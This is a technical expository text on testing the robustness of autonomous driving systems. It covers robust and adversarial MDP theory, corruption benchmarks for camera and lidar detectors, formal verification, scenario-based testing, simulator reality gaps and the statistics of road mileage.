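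The type of change depends only on which part of the mathematical description is replaced, because a data change can indirectly alter nearly everything else. Mud on a car's camera lens may cause the policy to choose different actions, which may take the car into the wrong lane and into states it would never have reached with a clean lens. The transition probabilities are still the same, since the same actions in that lane would have had the same effects with a clean lens.

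An engineer can choose what to include in the model's state. Ice is a different starting state if the state includes the road's grip, and a change in the transitions if it doesn't, but it is an environment change either way. The coloured patch that disabled motion-tracking software is a data change in this model too. Two streets that differ only in the patch have the same rewards and transitions, so an engineer can leave the patch out of the state and treat it as part of $O$.

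### Worst cases over transitions and over observations

Researchers have developed a separate theory of robustness for each side of this division. A *robust Markov decision process* covers uncertainty about the transitions. Iyengar (2005) represents it by attaching a set of possible probability distributions to each combination of state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the practical problem that estimates of these probabilities are often poor, while the best policy can be very sensitive to them. The goal is the policy with the best result under the worst transitions in a permitted set $\mathcal{P}$:

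$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; V(\pi; p)$$

The system always receives the true state. In a route-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal one, even when they had only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. For some choices of $\mathcal{P}$, finding the robust strategy takes hardly any more computation than finding the ordinary one.

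That convenience depends on a condition called rectangularity. In its simplest form, this means that the worst case for each pair of state and action can be chosen independently of the others. Grand-Clément shows that without such a condition, even determining how bad the worst case is for a given policy can be computationally intractable (NP-hard).

Memory can also become valuable. In one of his examples, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but which is which depends on which of two possible environments the system is in. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, whereas one with memory can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the worst-case total reward is about 4.3 with memory, compared with 2.4 without it. A car that tests its grip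 by braking gently on an empty stretch of road would benefit in the same way.

For changes in the observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An imagined adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a set $B(s)$ of permitted substitutes, for instance all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the next state follows from the true $s$:

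$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s) \in B(s)}\; V(\pi \circ \nu;\, p)$$

Here, $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy when it is given false states, and $p$ is the true transition probability, which the adversary cannot change. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary POMDP cannot model this problem because its observation probabilities are fixed and cannot represent an error chosen to do the most harm.

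Zhang and colleagues give a small example with three states in which the policy that would be optimal without an adversary earns no reward, because the adversary makes it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that acts at random still earns some. In some cases, no policy is best in every state. But they also prove that the loss is limited if the policy behaves similarly in a state and in all its permitted substitutes, and they base a training method on this result.

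This rewards invariance, one of the two routes to robustness that Jensen and colleagues describe. Invariance is a sensible aim when the lens is dirty, but not when the road is covered in ice that looks like wet tarmac.

"Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to either theory, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns readers not to confuse them. Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A shuttle that ignores its cameras and brakes at fixed points along an empty track is unaffected by mud on its lenses, but it will overshoot every stop on ice. A car that measures its grip may adjust its braking perfectly on any surface, ice included, but if it finds obstacles with a single camera, it can still hit something hidden by mud on the lens.

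Training for one kind of change might still help with the other in practice, but the evidence that Zhang and colleagues review is indirect. Pattanaik and colleagues trained systems against attacks on their observations but mainly evaluated them on changes in the environment. When Zhang and colleagues tested training methods of this type against strong attacks on the observations, the methods did not reliably help. Pinto and colleagues trained a system against an opponent acting in the same environment and found that it coped better with changes in mass and friction. Both the training and the test involved changes to the environment, so this result doesn't show whether the protection carries over to changes in observations. A direct answer would require training one system for each kind of change and testing both systems on both kinds.

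### A braking example

The interaction between the two kinds of change can be worked out exactly for a car that brakes for an obstacle. The earlier formula for braking distance left out the reaction time $t$. With it, the car stops after a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\mu$ the friction, as before, and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. Let the speed be 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) and the reaction time half a second. The detection distance belongs to the observation function, because it determines how close the obstacle has to be before it shows up in the car's inputs. Friction belongs to the transitions.

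| Conditions | Detection distance | Friction $\mu$ | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, good grip | 30 m | 0.7 | 23.9 m | Stops with 6.1 m to spare |
| Very dirty lens | 20 m | 0.7 | 23.9 m | Crashes at 7.3 m/s |
| Very slippery road | 30 m | 0.3 | 45.7 m | Crashes at 9.6 m/s |
| Slightly dirty lens | 26 m | 0.7 | 23.9 m | Stops with 2.1 m to spare |
| Slightly slippery road | 30 m | 0.55 | 28.4 m | Stops with 1.6 m to spare |
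| Slightly dirty lens and slightly slippery road | 26 m | 0.55 | 28.4 m | Crashes at 5.0 m/s |

The very dirty lens and the very slippery road need separate tests. An engineer can add mud to recorded images and find that detection has fallen to 20 metres, but this test won't measure the effect of friction. On the very slippery road, the images are perfect and the car detects the obstacle at the usual 30 metres, yet the crash is the worst in the table. A braking test on a wet track with a clean lens would reveal that problem, but not the effect of a dirty lens on detection.

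The last three rows show why testers also need joint tests, as they did for heavy snow. In good conditions the car has 6.1 metres to spare. The slightly dirty lens uses up 4 metres and the slightly slippery road uses up 4.5, so the car has enough room for either one but not both.

Separate tests would find that the car is safe on a good road if it detects the obstacle from at least 23.9 metres away, and safe with a clean lens if friction is at least 0.51. But some combinations within those limits are unsafe. When both are at their limits, the car needs 30 metres to stop and detects the obstacle at 23.9. The true limit is a curve along which lower friction requires earlier detection, and testers can find it only by varying friction and detection distance together.

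A joint test can also show whether the car adapts. With the slightly dirty lens on the slightly slippery road, a car that slowed to 14.2 metres per second beforehand would stop in 25.8 metres, just short of the obstacle.

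## How is robustness to data changes tested?

Engineers test robustness to data changes by altering a model's inputs without changing the situation they represent. They can run these tests open-loop, on recordings, because the right response to each recording stays the same.

### From a labelled dataset to a verdict

The tester first chooses a model, which must stay unchanged between measurements, and a dataset that people have already labelled with the right answers. For a pedestrian detector, this dataset could be a few thousand street images in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. The tester then lists the changes to apply and their severities, such as mud over 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the lens.

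Each altered image keeps the labels of the original, so it doesn't need to be labelled again. But the change must not destroy what the label describes. If mud hides a pedestrian completely, the labelled box is still in the right place, but no detector could find the pedestrian from that image. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of altered handwritten digits, began with 31 kinds of image corruption and set the severity so that models did worse but the content of the image survived, so a blurred 7, for example, should still look like a 7.

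The tester then runs the model on the original and altered images, measures the drop in performance, and compares it with the tolerance. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend requirements that have a true-or-false answer, which usually means setting a threshold. They warn that a threshold for one component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how that threshold affects the safety of the whole system. For example, if mud lowers a detector's performance by only one percentage point, the additional pedestrians it misses might be far away on the pavement or directly in front of the car.

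### Corruption tests

Tests of non-malicious damage usually follow the model of ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five severities, so the 50,000 original photographs yield 3.75 million test images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019).

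Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To make the results comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100 per cent by definition.

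Suppose, with invented figures, that AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of foggy images wrong at the five severities, and a newer model gets 32, 42, 52, 62 and 72 per cent wrong. The sums are 350 and 260, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 260/350, or 74 per cent.

Part of that advantage may come from the newer model's higher accuracy on clean images. If AlexNet gets 44 per cent of clean images wrong and the newer model only 24 per cent, fog has added 130 points to AlexNet's total over the five severities (350 − 5 × 44) and 140 to the newer model's (260 − 5 × 24). The *relative* corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 140/130, or 108 per cent. The newer model is still the better choice for foggy images, but fog increases its error slightly more.

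Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 per cent and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. However, the relative figures suggested that robustness itself had declined. These figures are closer to Freiesleben and Grote's definition, which measures change from a starting point.

Both figures are averages, so neither is enough to decide whether a model meets that definition. A tester who has set a tolerance has to check each corruption at each severity separately.

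Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train networks on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other types. A model trained on all 15 corruptions might therefore do well on the benchmark but badly on a corruption it had not been trained on.

### Adversarial tests

A corruption test measures average performance over a list of changes, while an adversarial test searches for the worst change within a limit. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, the two quantities are

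$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p < b\big)$$

On the left, $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$. On the right, $\delta$ is a change that someone adds to the image, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size and $b$ is the limit on that size. The limit is usually so small that a person would hardly notice the change, so the label can stay the same.

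A search program starts from an unaltered image, estimates which small adjustments would most increase the model's error, and makes them. It repeats this until the model's answer changes or the search stops without success. If the program has access to the model's internal calculations, it can compute the most damaging adjustments directly. Otherwise it has to try many inputs and compare the outputs.

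Finding a small change that makes the model misclassify an image disproves the claim that the model is robust for that image. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences.

Worst-case tests are relevant to natural changes as well as to security, because the definition of robustness covers every change in its domain, including the worst one. For example, a tester could use the same kind of search to find where on the lens a patch of mud most reduces a detector's accuracy, and might discover that a small patch in one place is worse than a large patch elsewhere.

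### Formal verification

For some models and some changes, engineers can prove that no permitted change will alter the answer. Suppose a very small model calculates a score from two brightness values,

$$z = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$$

and reports a pedestrian if $z$ is above zero. At $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the score is 1.5. If each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the score can fall by at most $5\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ it cannot fall below 0.5, so the model will report a pedestrian for every combination of values within that limit, including all those that nobody has tried.

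The true limit for this model is a change of size 0.3, where the score can reach zero. A search that found a harmful change of size 0.35 would give an upper bound on the model's robustness, and the proof for 0.2 gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues classify adversarial testing as a way to find upper bounds and formal verification as a way to find lower bounds.

A real network has far more inputs and many layers of non-linear calculation, so finding the exact limit can take too much computing time. Many verification programs instead calculate a range that is certain to contain the output. If the range is too wide, the proof fails even though the network may be robust. Wang and colleagues also describe statistical verification, which concerns the probability that a model stays correct under random changes instead of guaranteeing that it stays correct under all of them.

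A proof of this kind normally covers one trained model, one input and one precisely defined set of changes, so it does not carry over to another image. If the set includes only slight changes to each pixel, it leaves out mud, which changes some pixels a lot. The proof shows that the model's answer stays the same under the changes in the set, but not that the answer is right.

### Camera and lidar benchmarks for driving

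Benchmarks for driving mostly test 3D detection, in which a model places a 3D box around each nearby object. Many start from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports that nuScenes-C and KITTI-C, which uses another driving dataset, draw on a set of 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data. RoboBEV tests models that build a bird's-eye view of the scene, and Robo3D tests lidar models. MultiCorrupt tests models that combine both sensors, at three severities from mild noise to extreme failure, according to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026).

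Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, built on this work with 16 corruptions of the nuScenes validation data. Ten of them are individual corruptions:

| Corruption | Sensor | What the tester varies | Mildest level | Severest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera crash | Camera | Camera views lost, out of six | 2 | 5 |
| Frame lost | Camera | Share of frames lost | 2/6 | 5/6 |
| Cross sensor | Lidar | Laser beams removed, out of 32 | 8 | 20 |
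| Crosstalk | Lidar | Interference from other light pulses | 3% | 12% |
| Incomplete echo | Lidar | Drop ratio for affected readings | 75% | 95% |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | Probability of a frozen frame | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | Angle between sensors, and its probability | 1°, 0.2 | 3°, 0.6 |
| Motion blur | Both | Size of random jitter | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Fog | Both | Visibility | 300 m | 50 m |
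| Snow | Both | Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 70 mm |

The other six combine a camera crash or lost frames with one of the three lidar faults. For each corruption $i$, Liu and colleagues calculate a *resilience score*, the average score over three severities as a share of the score on clean data:

$$RS_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \text{Acc}_{i,l}}{3 \times \text{Acc}^{\text{clean}}}$$

For detectors, $\text{Acc}$ is the nuScenes detection score (NDS). It combines mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false reports, with measures of how accurately the detector describes their position, size and movement. NDS and mAP both run from 0 to 100 here. mAP is an average over types of object, so it can hide large differences between them. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) has an mAP of 74.9 on clean data, but scores 93.4 for pedestrians and 32.8 for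 construction vehicles.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested five of the same six detectors with a whole type of sensor removed, which MSC-Bench never does. The first two columns of figures below come from Liu and colleagues, and the other three from Zhang, Wang and Zuo. The two teams used different set-ups, so small differences between their figures mean little.

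| Detector | NDS, clean | Mean resilience score (%) | mAP, clean | mAP without lidar | mAP without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

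Is-Fusion scores highest on clean data, but CMT keeps a larger share of its own clean score under corruption and did best on 12 of the 16 corruptions. Camera crashes, lost frames and incomplete echoes each did little harm alone, but scores fell substantially when an incomplete echo coincided with either camera fault. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports larger losses when both sensors are corrupted than when only one is. Liu and colleagues applied the same corruptions to four models that build road maps, and snow cut the models' mAP from 62–75 to 19–24.

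Four detectors that kept more than half their score on MSC-Bench detected almost nothing without lidar, even though all six cameras were working. A camera-only detector in the same study reached 32.6 mAP, so the images contained enough information to do better. Zhang, Wang and Zuo suggest that the detectors had learned to rely too heavily on lidar, and that useless lidar data then degraded the representation that both sensors share.

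Zhang, Wang and Zuo had an interest in showing these failures because they were promoting a rival design, Grace-BEV. But *CrossRay3D* (2025) also reports that TransFusion fails without lidar, and attributes this to TransFusion's two-stage design. *ModalPatch* (2026) reports that even CMT gives no meaningful detections when both sensors drop out together, and proposes filling in the missing data with predictions from earlier frames.

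CMT copes better with the loss of lidar partly because its developers removed one sensor or the other from half of its training samples. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained BEVFusion in this way, its mAP without lidar rose only to 12.1, and its mAP on clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Grace-BEV, which adds a camera pathway that works without lidar, reached 32.8 without lidar and 68.3 on clean data. When the researchers trained Grace-BEV with examples of camera loss but not lidar loss, it reached only 5.2 without lidar.

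The weather tests show that an average score can hide differences in performance. The table gives mAP in simulated snow for BEVFusion, which uses cameras and lidar, and for CenterPoint, which uses only lidar.

| Detector | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Average in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 28.1 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
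| CenterPoint | 56.3 | 54.7 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 11.9 | 1.3 | 27.9 |

BEVFusion has the better average, but CenterPoint does better at the three highest severities, where the extra sensor seems to reduce performance. With a tolerance of 10 points, both detectors are robust to snow only at severity 1. BEVFusion tolerates fog much better than snow. It loses 9 points at severity 4, and its loss exceeds the tolerance only at severity 5.

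### Accuracy or stability?

All these scores compare a model's outputs with the right answers. A tester can also compare the outputs before and after a change, without checking whether either is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this in 2019 with short sequences in which, for example, a photograph gradually tilts or brightens. They counted how often the model's answer changed from one frame to the next, and concluded that this count measures something different from robustness to corruption.

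Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that accuracy measures how well a model does its task and has no theoretical justification as a measure of robustness. For example, two detectors could each find 90 of 100 pedestrians through a clean lens and 90 through a muddy one. The first might find the same 90 both times, while the second misses 10 it had found and finds the 10 it had missed. Their accuracy would be identical, but the mud would have changed 20 of the second detector's answers.

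Carvalho and colleagues propose a measure called *posterior agreement*, which is based on the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. A simplified version multiplies each answer's probability before the change by its probability after it, then adds the products. Suppose a model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "cyclist" 0.1. If these probabilities stay the same after the change, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they shift to 0.55 and 0.45, it falls to 0.54. The answer is still "pedestrian", so neither accuracy nor a count of changed answers would show that the model is now close to making a mistake.

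Carvalho and colleagues report that their measure distinguished between models better than accuracy-based measures did in tests with adversarial changes and with images from new sources. It also requires no labels, so a fleet operator could apply it to unlabelled recordings.

A model that reports a pedestrian in every image is perfectly stable, because its output never changes, but it is useless. Stability therefore cannot replace accuracy in a safety claim, though testing for it can reveal weaknesses that accuracy tests miss.

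### What a pass establishes

Passing a corruption test shows that a detector's score on a particular set of recordings stayed within the tolerance under the tested changes and severities. To conclude that the detector will cope with dirt and bad weather on the road, the tester has to assume that the list of changes is complete, the simulated changes resemble real ones, and the right answers have not changed.

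The results without lidar show how much can depend on a single change missing from the list. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that many methods for making detectors robust concentrate on predefined corruptions or the failure of whole sensors. Developers can also tune a model to a published list, and the more closely they do so, the less informative its score is about changes that are not on the list. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 74 papers that measured an additional requirement such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve that score, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures.

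Simulations also build in assumptions about the real world. Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave the lidar data unchanged in their night tests, so CenterPoint scores 56.3 at every severity. They represent a lost camera by a black image and report 57.8 mAP for SparseFusion without cameras, while *CrossRay3D* describes SparseFusion as unable to function if either sensor is completely unavailable. How testers simulate the loss may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues specify fog by visibility and snow by millimetres per hour, so testers can at least compare these levels with weather records. Separate experiments are needed to test whether scores on artificial corruptions predict performance under natural shifts.

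Whether the right answer has changed depends on which part of the car is being tested. Fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres doesn't move the vehicles, so the labels remain correct for a detector, but a planner should now choose a lower speed. With a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5, a car can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at about 71 km/h or less. A planner that kept to 100 km/h because the road was clear in the original recording would pass a test of stability but be unable to stop in time.

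## How is robustness to environment changes tested?

Testers put the complete driving system into a changed situation, let it act in a closed loop, and judge what happens. The possible situations are unlimited, so much of the work is describing them and choosing which ones to test.

### From operating conditions to scenarios

Testing usually starts from the operational design domain. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) divides operating conditions into three categories. *Scenery* is everything that stays in place, such as lanes, signs, junctions, the road surface and temporary structures. It includes traffic lights, even though their signals change. *Environmental conditions* are weather, particles in the air, light and data connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the car itself.

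The taxonomy's "environmental" heading is narrower than the term "environment change", which can fall under any of the three headings. The taxonomy also mixes changes in the environment with changes in the data, since poor light may affect only the camera, while a closed lane changes the right response.

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain from the *target operational domain*, the conditions where people will use the car. If a city has roadworks every week and the developers didn't provide for them, comparing the two domains reveals the gap before the car arrives. ISO calls for tests inside the design domain, at its boundary and outside it.

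A *scenario* combines a list of conditions with events and the behaviour of road users over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel et al., 2018) proposes three levels of detail for scenarios. The table applies them to a lane closed by cones, using invented figures.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | Cones close the car's lane, and it has to merge into the next lane, where another car is travelling |
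| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Cones 5 to 15 m apart, approach speed 30 to 70 km/h, light from 10 lux (a lit street at night) to 10,000 lux (an overcast day) |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Cones 15 m apart, 70 km/h, 10 lux |

Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, and a continuous range contains infinitely many of them. Logical scenarios are useful for stating technical requirements. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used them to specify an automated lane-keeping system, working from a UN regulation.

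A scenario becomes a *test case* when it has criteria for passing and failing, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. For the lane closure, the car might have to avoid touching any cone or vehicle, stay out of the closed area, and get past the roadworks within a minute of reaching them. Without the last requirement, a car that stopped at the first cone and stayed there would pass.

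### Choosing which scenarios to run

With only three parameters, testers could come close to testing every combination. Varying the spacing in steps of 1 metre and the speed in steps of 5 km/h, with ten levels of light, gives 11 × 9 × 10 = 990 combinations. At 30 seconds per run, one computer would finish in just over eight hours.

But the outcome also depends on rain, the curve of the road, the width of the open lane, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. Seven more parameters with ten values each raise the total to 9.9 billion combinations. Testing them all would take one computer about 9,400 years. A thousand computers would need more than nine years for one functional scenario, and the developers would have changed the software long before then.

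*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering every combination of a few parameters instead of all of them. In pairwise testing, each value of each parameter meets each value of every other parameter at least once. Suppose testers allow three values each for cone spacing, speed and light. There are 27 combinations, but nine runs cover every pair:

| Cone spacing | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
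|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Day | Dusk | Night |
| 10 m | Dusk | Night | Day |
| 15 m | Night | Day | Dusk |

The saving grows quickly. For the ten parameters above, 121 runs are enough to include every pair of values. Testers who choose this method assume that most failures need only one or two unfavourable conditions. If the car fails only when widely spaced cones, high speed and darkness coincide, the nine runs miss the problem because they include each pair of those conditions but never all three together.

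Tools can cover larger combinations, but this takes more resources. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a program that repeatedly selects the scenario that adds the most coverage. The program found numerous failures in Apollo, an open-source driving system, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). Testers can use rules to exclude combinations that make no sense. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) gives the example of a car crossing a two-lane motorway.

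Combinatorial tests often use intervals, so exact values still have to be chosen from them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that draws these values at random, often with the probabilities found in real traffic, and then groups the results to find representative hazardous cases.

Random sampling will seldom find dangerous scenarios if they are rare. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) contrasts sampling and combinatorial testing with *guided search*, in which the result of one run helps choose the next. Suppose the car clears the cones by 60 centimetres at 50 km/h and by 40 centimetres at 60 km/h. The search program would try higher speeds next, then vary the light or the spacing wherever the clearance was smallest, until the car hit a cone or the budget ran out.

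Guided search is the better way to find faults for engineers to fix, but its results don't give a real-world failure rate. If the car fails in 300 of 1,000 searched runs, it might fail in only one of 10,000 lane closures on the road, because the program selects scenarios that are likely to cause failures. To estimate a rate, testers have to draw scenarios with realistic probabilities or correct for the difference.

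### Judging a run

Prediction error is a poor measure of success. A planned path that lies 30 centimetres to one side of a human driver's path may knock over every cone, while a path a metre to the other side may be harmless. Testers therefore count collisions and departures from the lane or road, and record how much of the route the car completes. They also measure near misses, commonly by *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

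$$TTC = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If the car is 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite even with a gap of 2 metres, so testers also need to check the following distance.

A safe distance in one environment can be unsafe in another. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* discusses the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres an hour. At 100 km/h, that is 50 metres. A car with a reaction time $t$ that can brake at $a_1$, behind a car that can brake at $a_2$, needs a gap of about

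$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_1} - \frac{v^2}{2a_2}$$

if its own brakes are no better than those of the car ahead. With a reaction time of one second and equal braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, it needs 28 metres, so 50 is plenty. Suppose that on snow it can brake at only 2 m/s² while the car in front, with better tyres, manages 3. It then needs 92 metres.

A car that was safe a moment ago can become unsafe when snow starts to settle, without any driving error. Fraunhofer would check whether the car could still avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, and how long it needs to restore a safe gap. Testers can examine this only with scenarios in which conditions change during the run.

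### Simulator, test track and public road

Where a test takes place limits what it can show. Some tests combine simulation with real driving. In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, a real vehicle moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In a *mixed-reality* test, a computer adds virtual objects, such as a cone, to the data from the vehicle's real sensors.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
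|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of variations, including crashes | Effects of real sensors, brakes and tyres |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | How a real vehicle carries out the software's commands | Errors that arise from real sensor data |
| Mixed reality | How the software handles added obstacles in real sensor data | Effects that the virtual objects fail to reproduce |
| Test track | Physical behaviour in staged emergencies | Events that nobody staged |
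| Public road | Behaviour in the traffic that is actually there | Most rare events, and conditions elsewhere |

The 2026 survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* defines the *reality gap* as the difference between something observed in a simulation and its counterpart in the real world. Simulators can also produce different outcomes when engineers repeat the same run, so passing a simulated test once is weak evidence. This problem is separate from the reality gap but makes the gap harder to measure.

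Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap by driving a small model car round indoor tracks and repeating the drives in simulation and in both mixed forms. They tested both an end-to-end driving model, which steered from camera images, and a chain of separate modules, which found obstacles with lidar. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

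| System | Track | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end | Obstacles in and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end | Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
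| Modular | Obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular | Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator gave misleading results in three of the six comparisons. The end-to-end system did very badly at the bend in simulation, but the real car succeeded there on every run. The simulator also did not show the end-to-end system's failure in the unfamiliar room or the modular system's trouble at the bend.

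Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's failures to how it perceived obstacles with a real lidar. When they gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a turning radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8, but this mattered less than the unrealistic sensor data.

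The end-to-end model had learned from real camera images, so using the simulator's images was itself a data change. An engineer who simulates an environment change may therefore unintentionally test both kinds of change at once. Artificial images don't always make the task harder, since the same model drove through the simulated version of the unfamiliar room without a mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulated room lacked the visual differences that caused it problems in the real one.

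These samples are small and come from a model car driven indoors. If real and simulated runs of the modular system were equally likely to fail at the bend, all four failures would occur in the eight real runs about 4% of the time. The gap could also be much larger or smaller for a full-sized car on a street. Still, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of a small car with its digital copy, also found that only some results carried over. It suggests that the model's uncertainty in the simulator can help predict some physical outcomes.

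### What road mileage can prove

Driving on public roads avoids the reality gap, but serious failures are rare, so it takes an enormous distance to measure them. Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of failing in every mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it completes $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

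$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives a million miles without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most three times per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied statistics of this kind to deaths on American roads. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. If one death occurred, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$, and the fleet would have to drive 435 million miles in total.

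Proving that a car is better than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates that it takes 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement and 30 billion to show a 99.9 per cent improvement, but criticizes the underlying statistics as inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

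Such calculations treat all miles as alike, which hides a difficulty with environment changes. The failure rate per mile is really a sum over kinds of situation,

$$\lambda = \sum_k r_k\, p_k$$

where $r_k$ is how often the car meets situation $k$ per mile and $p_k$ is the probability that it fails when it does.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a failure in a dry city, where a car meets a flooded street once in 100,000 miles. The fleet has met only about ten floods. At the same 95 per cent level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a car that fails in 26 per cent of floods. In a wetter city, where floods are ten times as common, such a car would meet about 100 floods in a million miles and fail in about 26 of them. That is more than eight times the limit of three failures per million miles calculated from the first city's record.

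In this example only $r_k$ has changed. A new city can also change $p_k$, for instance because drivers there leave smaller gaps, and it can add situations that the first city never had.

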